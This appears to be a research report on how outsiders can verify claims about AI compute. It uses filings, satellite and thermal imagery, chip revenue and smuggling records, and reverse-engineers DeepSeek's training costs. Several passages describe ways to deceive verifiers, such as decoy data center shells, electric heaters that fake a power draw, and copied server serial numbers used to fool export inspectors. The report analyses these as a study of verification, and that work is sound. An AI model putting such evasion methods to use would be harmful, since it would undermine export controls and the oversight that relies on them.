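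Filings are also useful because lawyers define the terms in them. SpaceX reports its "Nameplate Compute Draw", which is the number of installed chips multiplied by the power each draws. This figure excludes cooling and other overhead, and it does not represent actual consumption. An outsider can compare a defined figure like this with Epoch's, whereas an undefined phrase like "gigawatt training cluster" could mean several different things.

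But a company selling shares wants to look big, even when it is liable for what it says. In the June version of its filing, SpaceX still called itself the first company to deploy "a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". The same passage gives approximately 1.0 GW for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined.

Even that figure, which SpaceX gives for 31 March 2026, is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. SpaceX's first two clusters at Colossus 2 add up to 430 MW. Adding Epoch's 340 MW for Colossus 1 brings the total to 770 MW, about 230 MW less than SpaceX's figure. SpaceX may already have installed some chips for the next phase, since its measure counts installed chips whether or not they are running. It may also have assumed more power per chip than Epoch does. Epoch's own totals for early April add up to 830 MW, and the filing's figure is only 1.2 times that, so satellite images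 can't refute it. They could refute Musk's January claim because it was about four times the site's IT power.

The gap between the two accounts later narrowed. SpaceX gave its capacity as 1.4 GW in its quarterly report, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Epoch's figures for the two sites add up to 1.29 GW.

Companies' liability is much weaker for statements about plans than for statements about present facts. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many forecasts if the company labels them as forecasts and warns investors what could go wrong. The expected capacity and delivery dates in Fermi America's *Fermi Signs Credit Support Agreement with AMD and Announces Partnership* (2026) carry such a label. The protection does not cover forecasts made in an initial public offering, but even there a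 forecast that turns out to be wrong was not necessarily false when the company made it.

### Project Matador

Fermi America raised $746 million in October 2025 to build what it said would be the largest data center in the world, near Amarillo, Texas. For the site, which it calls Project Matador, the company first planned 11 GW and later 17 GW. It told investors it expected to open the first million square feet in April 2026 and to generate 1 GW by the end of that year.

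In April, the company's website described the first phase of construction as "already complete". Satellite images in Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) show that workers had cleared land but had not started on the first buildings. The site looked essentially the same as in February. At Abilene, by contrast, Crusoe finished the shell of one building and was putting the roof on a second within six months of starting work.

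Fermi's explanations changed. In February its chief executive, Toby Neugebauer, said the company had finished the first phase so quickly that it had paused construction while it waited for an air permit. Fermi announced the permit on 25 February, but the images showed no significant construction afterwards. In an interview for Axios' *Trump-branded AI data center megaproject stalls, CEO departs* (2026), Neugebauer conceded that he may have "misunderstood where the supply chain is" for cooling equipment and accepted this as a failure. He also acknowledged that the project needed a tenant to go ahead, but maintained that finding one wasn't a problem. He left the company the next day. By then, Fermi had disclosed in a filing that it no longer expected to have about 1.1 GW online by the end of 2026.

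The satellite images showed that there were no buildings, but observers needed Fermi's investor calls and filings to learn why. Its prospective tenant had pulled out in December, and in March its chief financial officer said that further construction would have to wait for a tenant and financing. Satellite images look the same whether a company has lost its customer or never meant to build. Shareholders have sued Fermi, alleging that it overstated tenant demand. The statement on its website may still be literally true if the "initial phase" consisted of preparing the ground.

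Fermi's prospects later improved. Fermi America's *Fermi Announces New Agreements with Investment-Grade Hyperscaler* (2026) reports that an unnamed large cloud company had agreed to prepay about $200 million towards 600 MW of power capacity. The two had not yet signed a final lease, and Fermi's earlier lease with TensorWave had ended. Asianet Newsable's *FRMI Stock Jumps After Fermi Secures $200M Prepayment With 'Unnamed Hyperscaler'* (2026) reports that Fermi then received funding under the agreement and that the *Financial Times* had identified the customer as Amazon.

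That payment is better evidence than anything on Fermi's website, because the customer could presumably inspect the site and its contracts before paying. But it is still a small commitment, less than 1% of the roughly $23 billion that filling 600 MW with working chips would cost under Epoch's cost model. In the same announcement, Fermi's new chief executive referred to "2.2 gigawatts of current capacity" and said the company did not yet have revenue or leases. He presumably meant power that Fermi has the permits or equipment to generate, but a hurried reader could mistake it for 2.2 GW of data centers.

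### Steel in Ajman and turbines in Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' study compares official statements with images of two sites. Its author helped annotate images for Epoch's directory, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch's work, but the comparisons do not depend on that work.

The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna is building a 100 MW data center. On 15 October 2024 Khazna announced that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows a building with unfinished foundations. The steel could in theory have gone up in the 18 days between the image and the announcement, but later images rule this out because they show the visible framework only nearing completion in August. The study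 notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna had first promised an operational site by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

The second site is Colossus 1 in Memphis. The study reports that xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but an aerial photograph showed 35 by April 2025. An estimate of the site's power supply based on the permits alone would have missed more than half of them. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and by October 2025 a satellite image showed 12.

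Substations at the same site gave another check. The city's utility had said that one of them would provide 150 MW. A third substation looked about the same size, so an analyst could infer another 150 MW, and the utility's plans later confirmed this. The utility also reported that xAI was receiving 150 MW in May 2025, out of the 300 MW it had requested. This is unusually good evidence because the utility meters the power and has less reason than xAI to exaggerate the data center's size.

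### What an empty data center would cost

Fermi and Khazna announced progress that observers could not see, and Musk announced capacity that lacked the necessary cooling. Nobody in these cases put up a fake building, but a more determined bluffer could build the shell, the coolers and the substation without installing any chips.

In Epoch's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion. A decoy without the servers and network would save $26 billion of that, or 68%, but would still cost roughly $12 billion for the building, land, power and cooling. That is about 16 times what Fermi raised from its investors. The decoy's cost would satisfy the separating condition only if being believed were worth less than $12 billion to the bluffer.

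A decoy may cost much less in practice. At the deleted figure of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first clusters at Colossus 2, a gigawatt would cost $2.7 billion. Morningstar calls this roughly a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark, which would put the benchmark near $11 million per megawatt. That is close to the $12 million in Epoch's model for construction alone, so the deleted figure almost certainly excludes the chips. xAI saved money by starting with an existing warehouse, and a bluffer could do the same. A bluffer could also leave out whatever satellites can't see, such as most of the indoor wiring.

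A partial decoy would be cheaper still and harder to expose. In January 2026 xAI had 239 MW of real capacity at Colossus 2. By Epoch's model, making the site look like it had a gigawatt would have taken about $9 billion of empty construction, while building the other 761 MW with chips would have cost $29 billion. Some of the fans would have been running, and a visitor to the first hall would have seen real servers.

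Honest developers also have empty buildings for a while, because they put up the shell and the cooling before the chips arrive. An owner with an empty hall can therefore say that the chips are on order, and can later make the claim true by buying them. A data center shell is a better bluff than a wooden decoy tank, because the money spent on it isn't wasted if the owner decides to install chips after all.

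### Heat, moving fans and power draw

An ordinary satellite photograph shows how many fans a site has, but not how fast they are turning. Drone video can show whether they are moving, and a thermal camera can show whether warm air is coming out. Epoch sometimes uses drones with both kinds of camera to work out when a site has started operating, which is practical in Tennessee but not over a closed site in a rival country.

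Thermal satellites may eventually do the same job. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 meters across. The fans at Omaha are 5.5 meters wide, so the satellite's images might show which cooling towers are working. They could at best show whether a chiller with two dozen small fans is warm as a whole. The Federation expects useful heat signatures from data centers at this resolution, but it lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research, so the method's accuracy is still unknown.

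A cold roof and motionless fans would be strong evidence against a claim that a site is training a model at full power. They would be weaker evidence of how many chips the site has, because the chips might be switched off. An amount of heat that doesn't match the claim is harder to interpret, since even a busy data center normally uses well under its full power capacity.

Power draw is the most direct of these signs. A utility's meter records it continuously, whereas a satellite photographs the site only for a moment at a time, often on a schedule the owner can look up. If the site generates its own electricity, as Colossus 2 does, observers can check whether the turbines are hot and how much gas arrives. A foreign government is unlikely to get a rival's meter readings, but it may be able to watch the power plant.

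A bluffer could respond by filling the building with electric heaters. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, running a gigawatt of heaters would cost about $440 million a year. Three years would cost $1.3 billion, which adds only about 11% to the price of a $12 billion decoy and is small next to the $26 billion saved on servers and network. Getting a gigawatt of electricity may be harder than paying for it, because developers with real chips are competing for the same turbines and grid connections. A state that controls its own power stations could avoid this problem. Its rival would then see warm roofs, turning fans and a heavily loaded power line, and would have to look for evidence that chips had been delivered.

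## Counting AI chips from production, sales and smuggling records

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and most of them publish their revenue. An analyst can therefore estimate how many chips exist without finding the buildings that house them. Allied statisticians similarly estimated German tank production in the Second World War from the serial numbers on captured tanks.

### Serial numbers on German tanks

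Suppose a factory numbers its tanks from 1 upwards, and the Allies capture four at random, the highest of which is number 60. The factory has built at least 60 tanks and probably some more. Call the highest number *m* and the number of captured tanks *k*. Below the highest number are *m* − *k* tanks that the Allies haven't seen, spread over *k* gaps, so the average gap is *m*/*k* − 1. The gap above the highest number should be about as long, which gives an estimated total of

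N ≈ m + m/k − 1

or 60 + 15 − 1 = 74 tanks. Four is a small sample, but it already casts doubt on much larger totals. If the factory had built 120 tanks, there would be only a 6% chance that four random ones all had numbers of 60 or below.

The statisticians estimated that Germany had built 327 tanks in August 1942, while the conventional intelligence estimate was 1,550. German records later showed 342. The statistical estimate for June 1940 was less accurate, at 169 tanks against a true figure of 122, but the conventional estimate was 1,000. The method could also correct an estimate upwards. Analysts used the wheels of two Panther tanks to estimate that Germany had built about 270 Panthers in February 1944, which was close to the true number of 276 and considerably more than the Allies had suspected.

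The formula works only if the serial numbers run in sequence, the sample is close to random and nobody has tampered with the numbers. If the Germans had stamped 600 on the highest-numbered of the four tanks, the estimate would have jumped from 74 to 749.

### From revenue to chips

Outsiders rarely see the serial numbers on AI chips, so they mostly estimate chip counts from financial data. Epoch AI estimates sales by Nvidia, the largest seller, by dividing the company's AI revenue by the prices of its chips. The revenue figure is good evidence because Nvidia is liable to its shareholders for it, but the prices are less certain. In 2024 Google reportedly ordered 400,000 GB200s for about $15 billion, or about $37,500 each. Revenue of $10 billion would represent about 267,000 chips at that price, but about 333,000 at $30,000 each.

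The supply of parts provides a check on estimates of how many AI chips exist. An AI chip needs silicon wafers, mostly from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly, and a factory that can package the two together. Epoch AI estimates the world's supply of each and calculates how much of it the estimated number of AI chips would have used. If those chips would have needed more memory than memory makers produced, the chip count must be too high. The supply figures are also partly estimates, but they come from different companies' accounts than the chip count does.

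Revenue also includes chips that are not yet running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips can take weeks or months after that to start running. This delay matters because the market is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months.

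### Dividing the total among owners

Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer buys, but it has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. For 2025, it attributes 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

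Analysts put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. Epoch raised it for 2025 because an unchanged share would have meant that Nvidia's part of Meta's capital spending fell during an AI building boom, which seemed unlikely. The result is plausible, but nobody outside the companies has checked it against an invoice. For Amazon and Google, Epoch considers it unlikely that the true share was as low as 5% or as high as 15%, but the higher figure is still three times the lower.

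Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and those of other makers. xAI had about 660,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch says was about 3% of the world total, so the total was roughly 20 million. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

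Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives 90% intervals for most owners and warns against comparing them carelessly. Even if two companies' intervals overlap, the company with the lower estimate may have no realistic chance of being ahead, because part of the uncertainty is about Nvidia's total sales and would shift both estimates in the same direction.

The ownership figures also depend on the site estimates in the previous section. Epoch estimates xAI's holdings from the capacity of xAI's data centers, and it uses ownership data to guess which chips other companies' data centers contain. The two datasets therefore sometimes agree because one was used to estimate the other.

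### How many chips Huawei makes

China's domestic production is harder to count. Its main AI chip is Huawei's Ascend, and estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. McGuire's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* reports that the US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a reported Huawei target of 400,000. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts the number at 805,000 and calls the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark."

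| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, all Chinese AI chips | 200,000 | not given |
| Huawei's plans, as reported | 300,000–400,000 | 1.5 million |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | about 300,000, with Chinese-made memory only |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

McGuire also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. SemiAnalysis's own post gives about that number for 2026, so he may have confused the two years.

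Epoch AI takes its Huawei volumes from other analysts, so the agreement between 800,000 and 805,000 is weaker evidence than it seems. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that its figure of 1.5 million for 2026 matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expects to ship, but half of that figure comes from another press report about Huawei's plans.

Huawei's revenue gives a rough check on how many AI chips it sold. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* puts the company's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025. If Huawei sold 200,000 chips, the average price was $37,500, close to the price of an Nvidia chip about five times as powerful. If it sold 800,000, the average was about $9,400. Epoch guesses that the best version of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, sells for $20,000, and at that price the revenue would cover 375,000 chips. The revenue is therefore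 evidence against 200,000 but doesn't confirm 800,000. Huawei also puts chips in its own data centers, and those may not be counted as sales.

### Yield, stockpiled dies and memory

A factory prints many copies of a chip's circuit on one silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The share of dies that work, called the yield, falls steeply as dies get larger. Huawei's main chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two large dies, and a standard wafer has room for roughly 80 such dies. According to *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), Gregory Allen's written testimony to the House science committee, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC expected to process 50,000 suitable wafers a month by the end of 2025. If a tenth of those went to the 910C and a fifth of the dies worked, Huawei would get 480,000 chips a year, or 960,000 if two fifths worked. SMIC doesn't publish its yield, so an analyst can justify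 either figure.

TSMC also made more than 2.9 million dies for Huawei, which ordered them through shell companies in violation of export controls. The 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues count for 2025 needed only 1.3 million dies. An analyst who looked only at SMIC would have missed this stockpile. That may explain part of the Commerce Department's low figure, if officials meant chips that China could make on its own.

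The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) set a tighter limit. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each. Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement of US export controls on HBM in December 2024 and when they took effect. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stacks to run out by the end of 2025 and China's own memory makers to supply about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

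Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese-made HBM is nearly the same, at 240,000. Its total is much higher because it adds 750,000 chips with slower, more plentiful memory, 430,000 that use leftover or smuggled HBM from earlier years, and 80,000 that use newly smuggled HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. They published ten days before Huawei released its plans for the 950 series, half of which apparently uses the slower memory.

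Investigators who took apart a Huawei 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. This rules out the claim that Huawei was making its best chip entirely from Chinese components, though a teardown of a few chips can't show how many others contain the same parts.

### What each side gains from its number

The Commerce Department enforces the export controls, and a low figure suggests that they work. A high figure helps anyone who wants to sell American chips to China, especially Nvidia, because it implies that Huawei will supply Chinese buyers anyway. McGuire says this concern partly drove the Trump administration's decision in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. He wants to keep the controls and argues that Huawei is falling behind.

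A high figure helps Huawei court customers but could prompt Washington to tighten the controls on memory. SemiAnalysis calls for stricter memory controls in its post, and its numbers, which show plenty of dies and little memory, support that policy. But China has asked the United States to relax the controls on memory, and according to Patel and colleagues it did not ask for more access to TSMC or to chip-printing machines. A government is unlikely to use its bargaining power to get something it already has in abundance, so the request is decent evidence that memory was scarce.

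Despite the dispute over Huawei's output, every estimate in the table contradicts the claim that Huawei already matches Nvidia in total computing power. McGuire's high case credits Huawei with 800,000 chips in 2025, which he finds provided only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's output. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, against 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. Huawei's output for the whole year would be less than the 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2.

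### Smuggled chips

Chipmakers' sales totals include smuggled chips, but the records show them going to another country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all AI compute in China.

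One method adds up known cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, though they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 missing. Nobody has shown that those went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

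Epoch then has to guess what share of chip smuggling is detected, since nobody has measured it. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The main text's median of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. In a simplified version of the calculation, if half of the chips in the known cases reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 176,000 chips, 25% would imply 564,000, and 10% would imply 1.4 million.

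The other method multiplies the number of sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal, by how many chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The resulting total ranges from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million, so this method is imprecise too. Epoch's central estimates are about 530,000 H100-equivalents from the cases and 700,000 from the sellers.

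The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, developed the seller method. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It described the data as "patchy and likely unreliable", and sellers can advertise chips they don't have. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Both ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch's seller model built on the CNAS figure, so the three estimates are more like revisions of one estimate than independent confirmations.

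Customs records are more independent. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler has to deceive Malaysian authorities but has much less reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may not come from smuggling, because customs offices classify goods differently.

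### Copied serial numbers

Exporters and American officials sometimes inspect data centers abroad to see whether exported chips are still there. Allen's testimony quotes a December 2024 investigation by The Information into how smugglers pass these checks. When smugglers heard an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of Supermicro servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other servers, so an inspector checking against a list would have found every serial number.

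The German tank numbers were reliable largely because the factories stamped them for their own use, whereas a smuggler knows that an inspector will read the number on a server. The label costs almost nothing to copy, so in Spence's terms it doesn't separate an honest owner from a smuggler. An inspector could do better by arriving unannounced, or by checking the chips electronically instead of reading the label. A registry of where each chip should be could also reveal the same number in two places, but only if someone reported the smuggled copy.

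### What a national count can establish

A count based on production includes chips in buildings that nobody has found in satellite images, so it can set a ceiling for a whole country. A survey of data centers can't do this while more than half of the world's capacity is missing from the directory. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025. Adding the top of the smuggling range raises the total to 2.8 million. Running at their eight-bit peak for 90 days, these chips could perform about 4.3 × 10²⁸ operations. A claim to have trained a model with more than that in the same time would almost certainly be false.

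The ceiling is higher than any one company could reach, because no Chinese company has all of the country's chips and no cluster runs at its peak. But it leaves out the chips China can use in foreign clouds, which the Institute for Progress estimates at about a million H100-equivalents. Renting these chips is generally legal, and they count toward the total of the country that houses them.

A national total also doesn't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that Google's AI laboratory can't use a large part of the company's computing capacity because Google rents it out or needs it for other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is an attempt to fill this gap for five leading developers. China's national total isn't enough to determine whether a developer such as DeepSeek had any banned Nvidia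 chips.

A count of a country's chips also can't show which of them trained a particular model. Meituan says it used 50,000 domestic chips for its trillion-parameter model. That would be 6% of Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output in 2025, or a quarter of what the Commerce Department expected all of China to make that year. By either figure China had enough chips, but Meituan may not have had 50,000 of them.

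## Working back from a finished model to its training compute and chips

A finished model offers some evidence of the chips and computing used to train it. Outsiders have practiced working back from this evidence most with DeepSeek, because it publishes its models' parameters and claims to have used surprisingly few resources. It released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1, which is V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning, in January 2025. It said it had trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a cut-down version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. According to TechRadar's *A look at the unbelievable Nvidia GPU that powers DeepSeek's AI global*, the news wiped $1 trillion off the value of American technology stocks. Many people suspected that DeepSeek had used more chips than it admitted, or forbidden ones.

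### The arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3

The usual estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how that parameter should change. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Most of its parameters belong to "experts", blocks that specialize during training, and in most layers the model sends each token to eight of 256 experts and to one more that it always uses. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives

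6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI compared this with what the chips could have done. DeepSeek had reported that its cluster took 3.7 days per trillion tokens, or about 55 days in total. At 1.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second for each chip, the peak for the whole run is

2,048 × (1.5 × 10¹⁵) × 55 × 86,400 ≈ 1.46 × 10²⁵ operations

so the implied utilization is about 23%.

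Epoch assumed the slower of two versions of the H800. The faster version has the same peak as an H100, which would lower the utilization to 17%. Measured against the H100's peak for 16-bit operations, which is half as high, the same run's utilization would be 34%. A utilization figure therefore means little without knowing which peak was used to calculate it.

All of these figures are believable. If DeepSeek had claimed to use 200 chips, utilization would have been over 200%, which is impossible, and 500 chips would have required an implausible 92%. At 40% utilization, DeepSeek could have finished the run in the same time with about 1,150 chips. Epoch therefore thought the main puzzle was why the run had been so expensive.

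Its explanation is that the experts were on different chips, which had to keep exchanging data. For every token, the cluster had to send 7,168 numbers of two bytes each to eight experts in each of 58 layers. Over the whole run, that is about 10²⁰ bytes. If all the data had gone over the network between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, this step alone would have taken more than 11 days, and training requires several similar transfers. DeepSeek's engineers made the chips calculate while data was moving and sent tokens mostly to experts on nearby chips.

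DeepSeek's efforts to reduce data transfers between chips are mild evidence that it really used H800s. The direct links between neighboring chips are slower on an H800 than on an H100, so engineers using H800s have more reason to reduce transfers. But the network between servers would have been a problem with H100s too.

### What a consistent account leaves open

Since V3 is open-weight, anyone can check its parameter count. Epoch multiplied the dimensions in the published configuration file and got 653 billion parameters for the experts, which fits DeepSeek's total. Outsiders have no comparable way to count the training tokens, chips or days. If DeepSeek had actually trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens with 4,096 chips, it could have reported half of each, and the implied utilization would still have been 23%.

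Epoch found the number of tokens reasonable for a model of this size and saw no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs. This shows that DeepSeek's claim was possible, but it is much weaker evidence that the claim was honest, because competent engineers who wanted to deceive would make their numbers consistent.

The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) similarly concluded that it is very difficult to work back from a finished result to certainty about the hardware. It calculated that DeepSeek's methods would allow the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, but could not confirm that DeepSeek had used those chips. It also found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded export controls. One approach would be to buy the same chips, rewrite DeepSeek's low-level software and see whether the training ran as fast as it should. This would be slow and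 expensive, and would only show again that the claim was feasible.

They suggested looking for secondary clues instead, such as a developer's power consumption, materials and staff. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) looked for clues in hiring, reasoning that a company has to say which skills it needs to hire the right people. An advertisement for engineers who can program Huawei chips would be a fairly good sign that the company uses them, since a misleading one would attract the wrong applicants. But it wouldn't show which model the chips had trained.

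The number format a model is trained in is another clue to which chips were used. DeepSeek trains its models in an eight-bit format called FP8, which Huawei's Ascend 910C does not support directly, as Tech Buzz China points out. This makes the 910C a less likely choice, but Huawei's newer 950 series does support FP8, so FP8 training is now weaker evidence against the use of Huawei chips.

Developers often don't disclose which chips they used. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. Zhipu AI was the only notable developer it found that disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Press reports had often said that DeepSeek also trained on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek didn't mention this in its own documents.

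### Three different costs

Much of the argument about DeepSeek's costs compared figures for different things.

| What the figure covers | Cost | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training V3 | $5.6 million | 2.79 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each |
| Turning V3 into R1 | $294,000 | DeepSeek's later paper in *Nature* |
| Servers that DeepSeek shares with its parent company | $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues' estimate, based on about 50,000 chips |

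The first figure was converted from chip-hours into dollars, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers and didn't rent the chips by the hour. According to TechRadar, The Next Platform made the same calculation but didn't know whether $2 per chip-hour was the going rate in China. At $3, the run would have cost $8.4 million.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, called the $6 million figure wrong and compared it to giving the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and many H20s, a weaker model for the Chinese market. The companies used the chips for trading, research, training and answering customers' questions. Operating the servers would cost another $944 million.

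Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that the paper's figure covers only the chip time for the training run. Both figures could therefore be right, since a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them, about 4%, for one run. But just the H800s and H100s in Patel and colleagues' estimate could have performed about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 55 days at their eight-bit peak, 57 times what V3 needed by DeepSeek's account. So if the estimate is right, DeepSeek could have used many more chips than it said, but this isn't evidence that it did.

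Some reports mixed up the two figures. Tom's Hardware reported in *AI disruptor DeepSeek's next-gen model delayed by Nvidia GPU export restrictions* that DeepSeek had trained R1 on a cluster of 50,000 chips, but Patel and colleagues had described a stock of chips spread over several places and uses, rather than a cluster.

R1 is a test of how well outsiders can estimate a training cost that the developer hasn't published. In January 2025, DeepSeek had not disclosed the compute for this stage of R1's training. Patel and colleagues thought it had withheld the figure deliberately, because the figure would have revealed that DeepSeek had more chips than people believed. Epoch estimated the cost from the number of training steps, the length of the answers and the number of answers per step, which it had to take from DeepSeek's earlier work. Its estimate was about $1 million, which it said was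 about equally likely to be too high or too low.

DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 147,000 chip-hours, or three days on the V3 cluster. If the figure is true, Epoch's method overestimated the cost by a factor of 3.4, and Patel and colleagues read too much into DeepSeek's silence. But DeepSeek is again the only source. The figure also excludes the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built from. Together, the two stages cost about $5.9 million.

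### Why capability is a poor guide to compute

An observer who distrusts a developer's account might try to estimate a model's training compute from how well the model performs. Some people doubted V3's figures because it did better than models that had used more compute. Epoch's example is Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute as V3 but did considerably worse on tests.

Better methods can explain that gap. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues cited estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about fourfold each year, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for up to tenfold. Llama 3 came out eight months before V3. At the fourfold rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 2.5 in that time, so it isn't surprising that V3 needed only half as much as Llama 3.

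The same estimates show that an observer could infer a model's training compute only imprecisely from its test results alone. Suppose a new model performs as well as one that took 10²⁵ operations to train two years earlier. If training methods became four times as efficient each year, the new model would have needed about 6 × 10²³ operations, or about 390 H800s for 55 days at the rate V3's chips achieved. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would have needed 10²³ operations, or about 60 chips over the same period. With the old methods, it would have needed about 6,200 chips.

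More compute doesn't guarantee a better model, even from the same company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released that February, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stage of training, where models learn to reason. Patel and colleagues had already observed that this stage produced quicker gains for less money than training a larger base model. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model, so Epoch's comparison is an outsider's estimate.

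Distillation weakens the link further, because the student benefits from compute that somebody else spent on the teacher. In one stage of R1's training, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on about 800,000 examples, most of them samples of reasoning. Epoch estimates that these contained 6.4 billion tokens, and V3 trained on them twice. By the formula above, that took about 2.8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of what V3 had needed. DeepSeek also used the samples to turn smaller models into reasoning models. These examples came from DeepSeek's own models, but training on a competitor's answers would have taken just as little compute.

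The University of Virginia's researchers thought DeepSeek had probably distilled a strong American model, because doing so would have been easy and useful. They proposed looking for traces of that model in the word choice of DeepSeek's model, but doubted that anyone could ever be certain. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. If so, an observer who counted only DeepSeek's own chips would be right about the compute but would overestimate how well DeepSeek could do without access to other developers' models.

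### How starting values depend on the chip

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a method for learning more about the hardware than the Virginia researchers had thought practical. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presents evidence that four Chinese developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. The United States requires a license to export these chips to China, and nobody has reported one. All of the evidence comes from parameters that the developers published.

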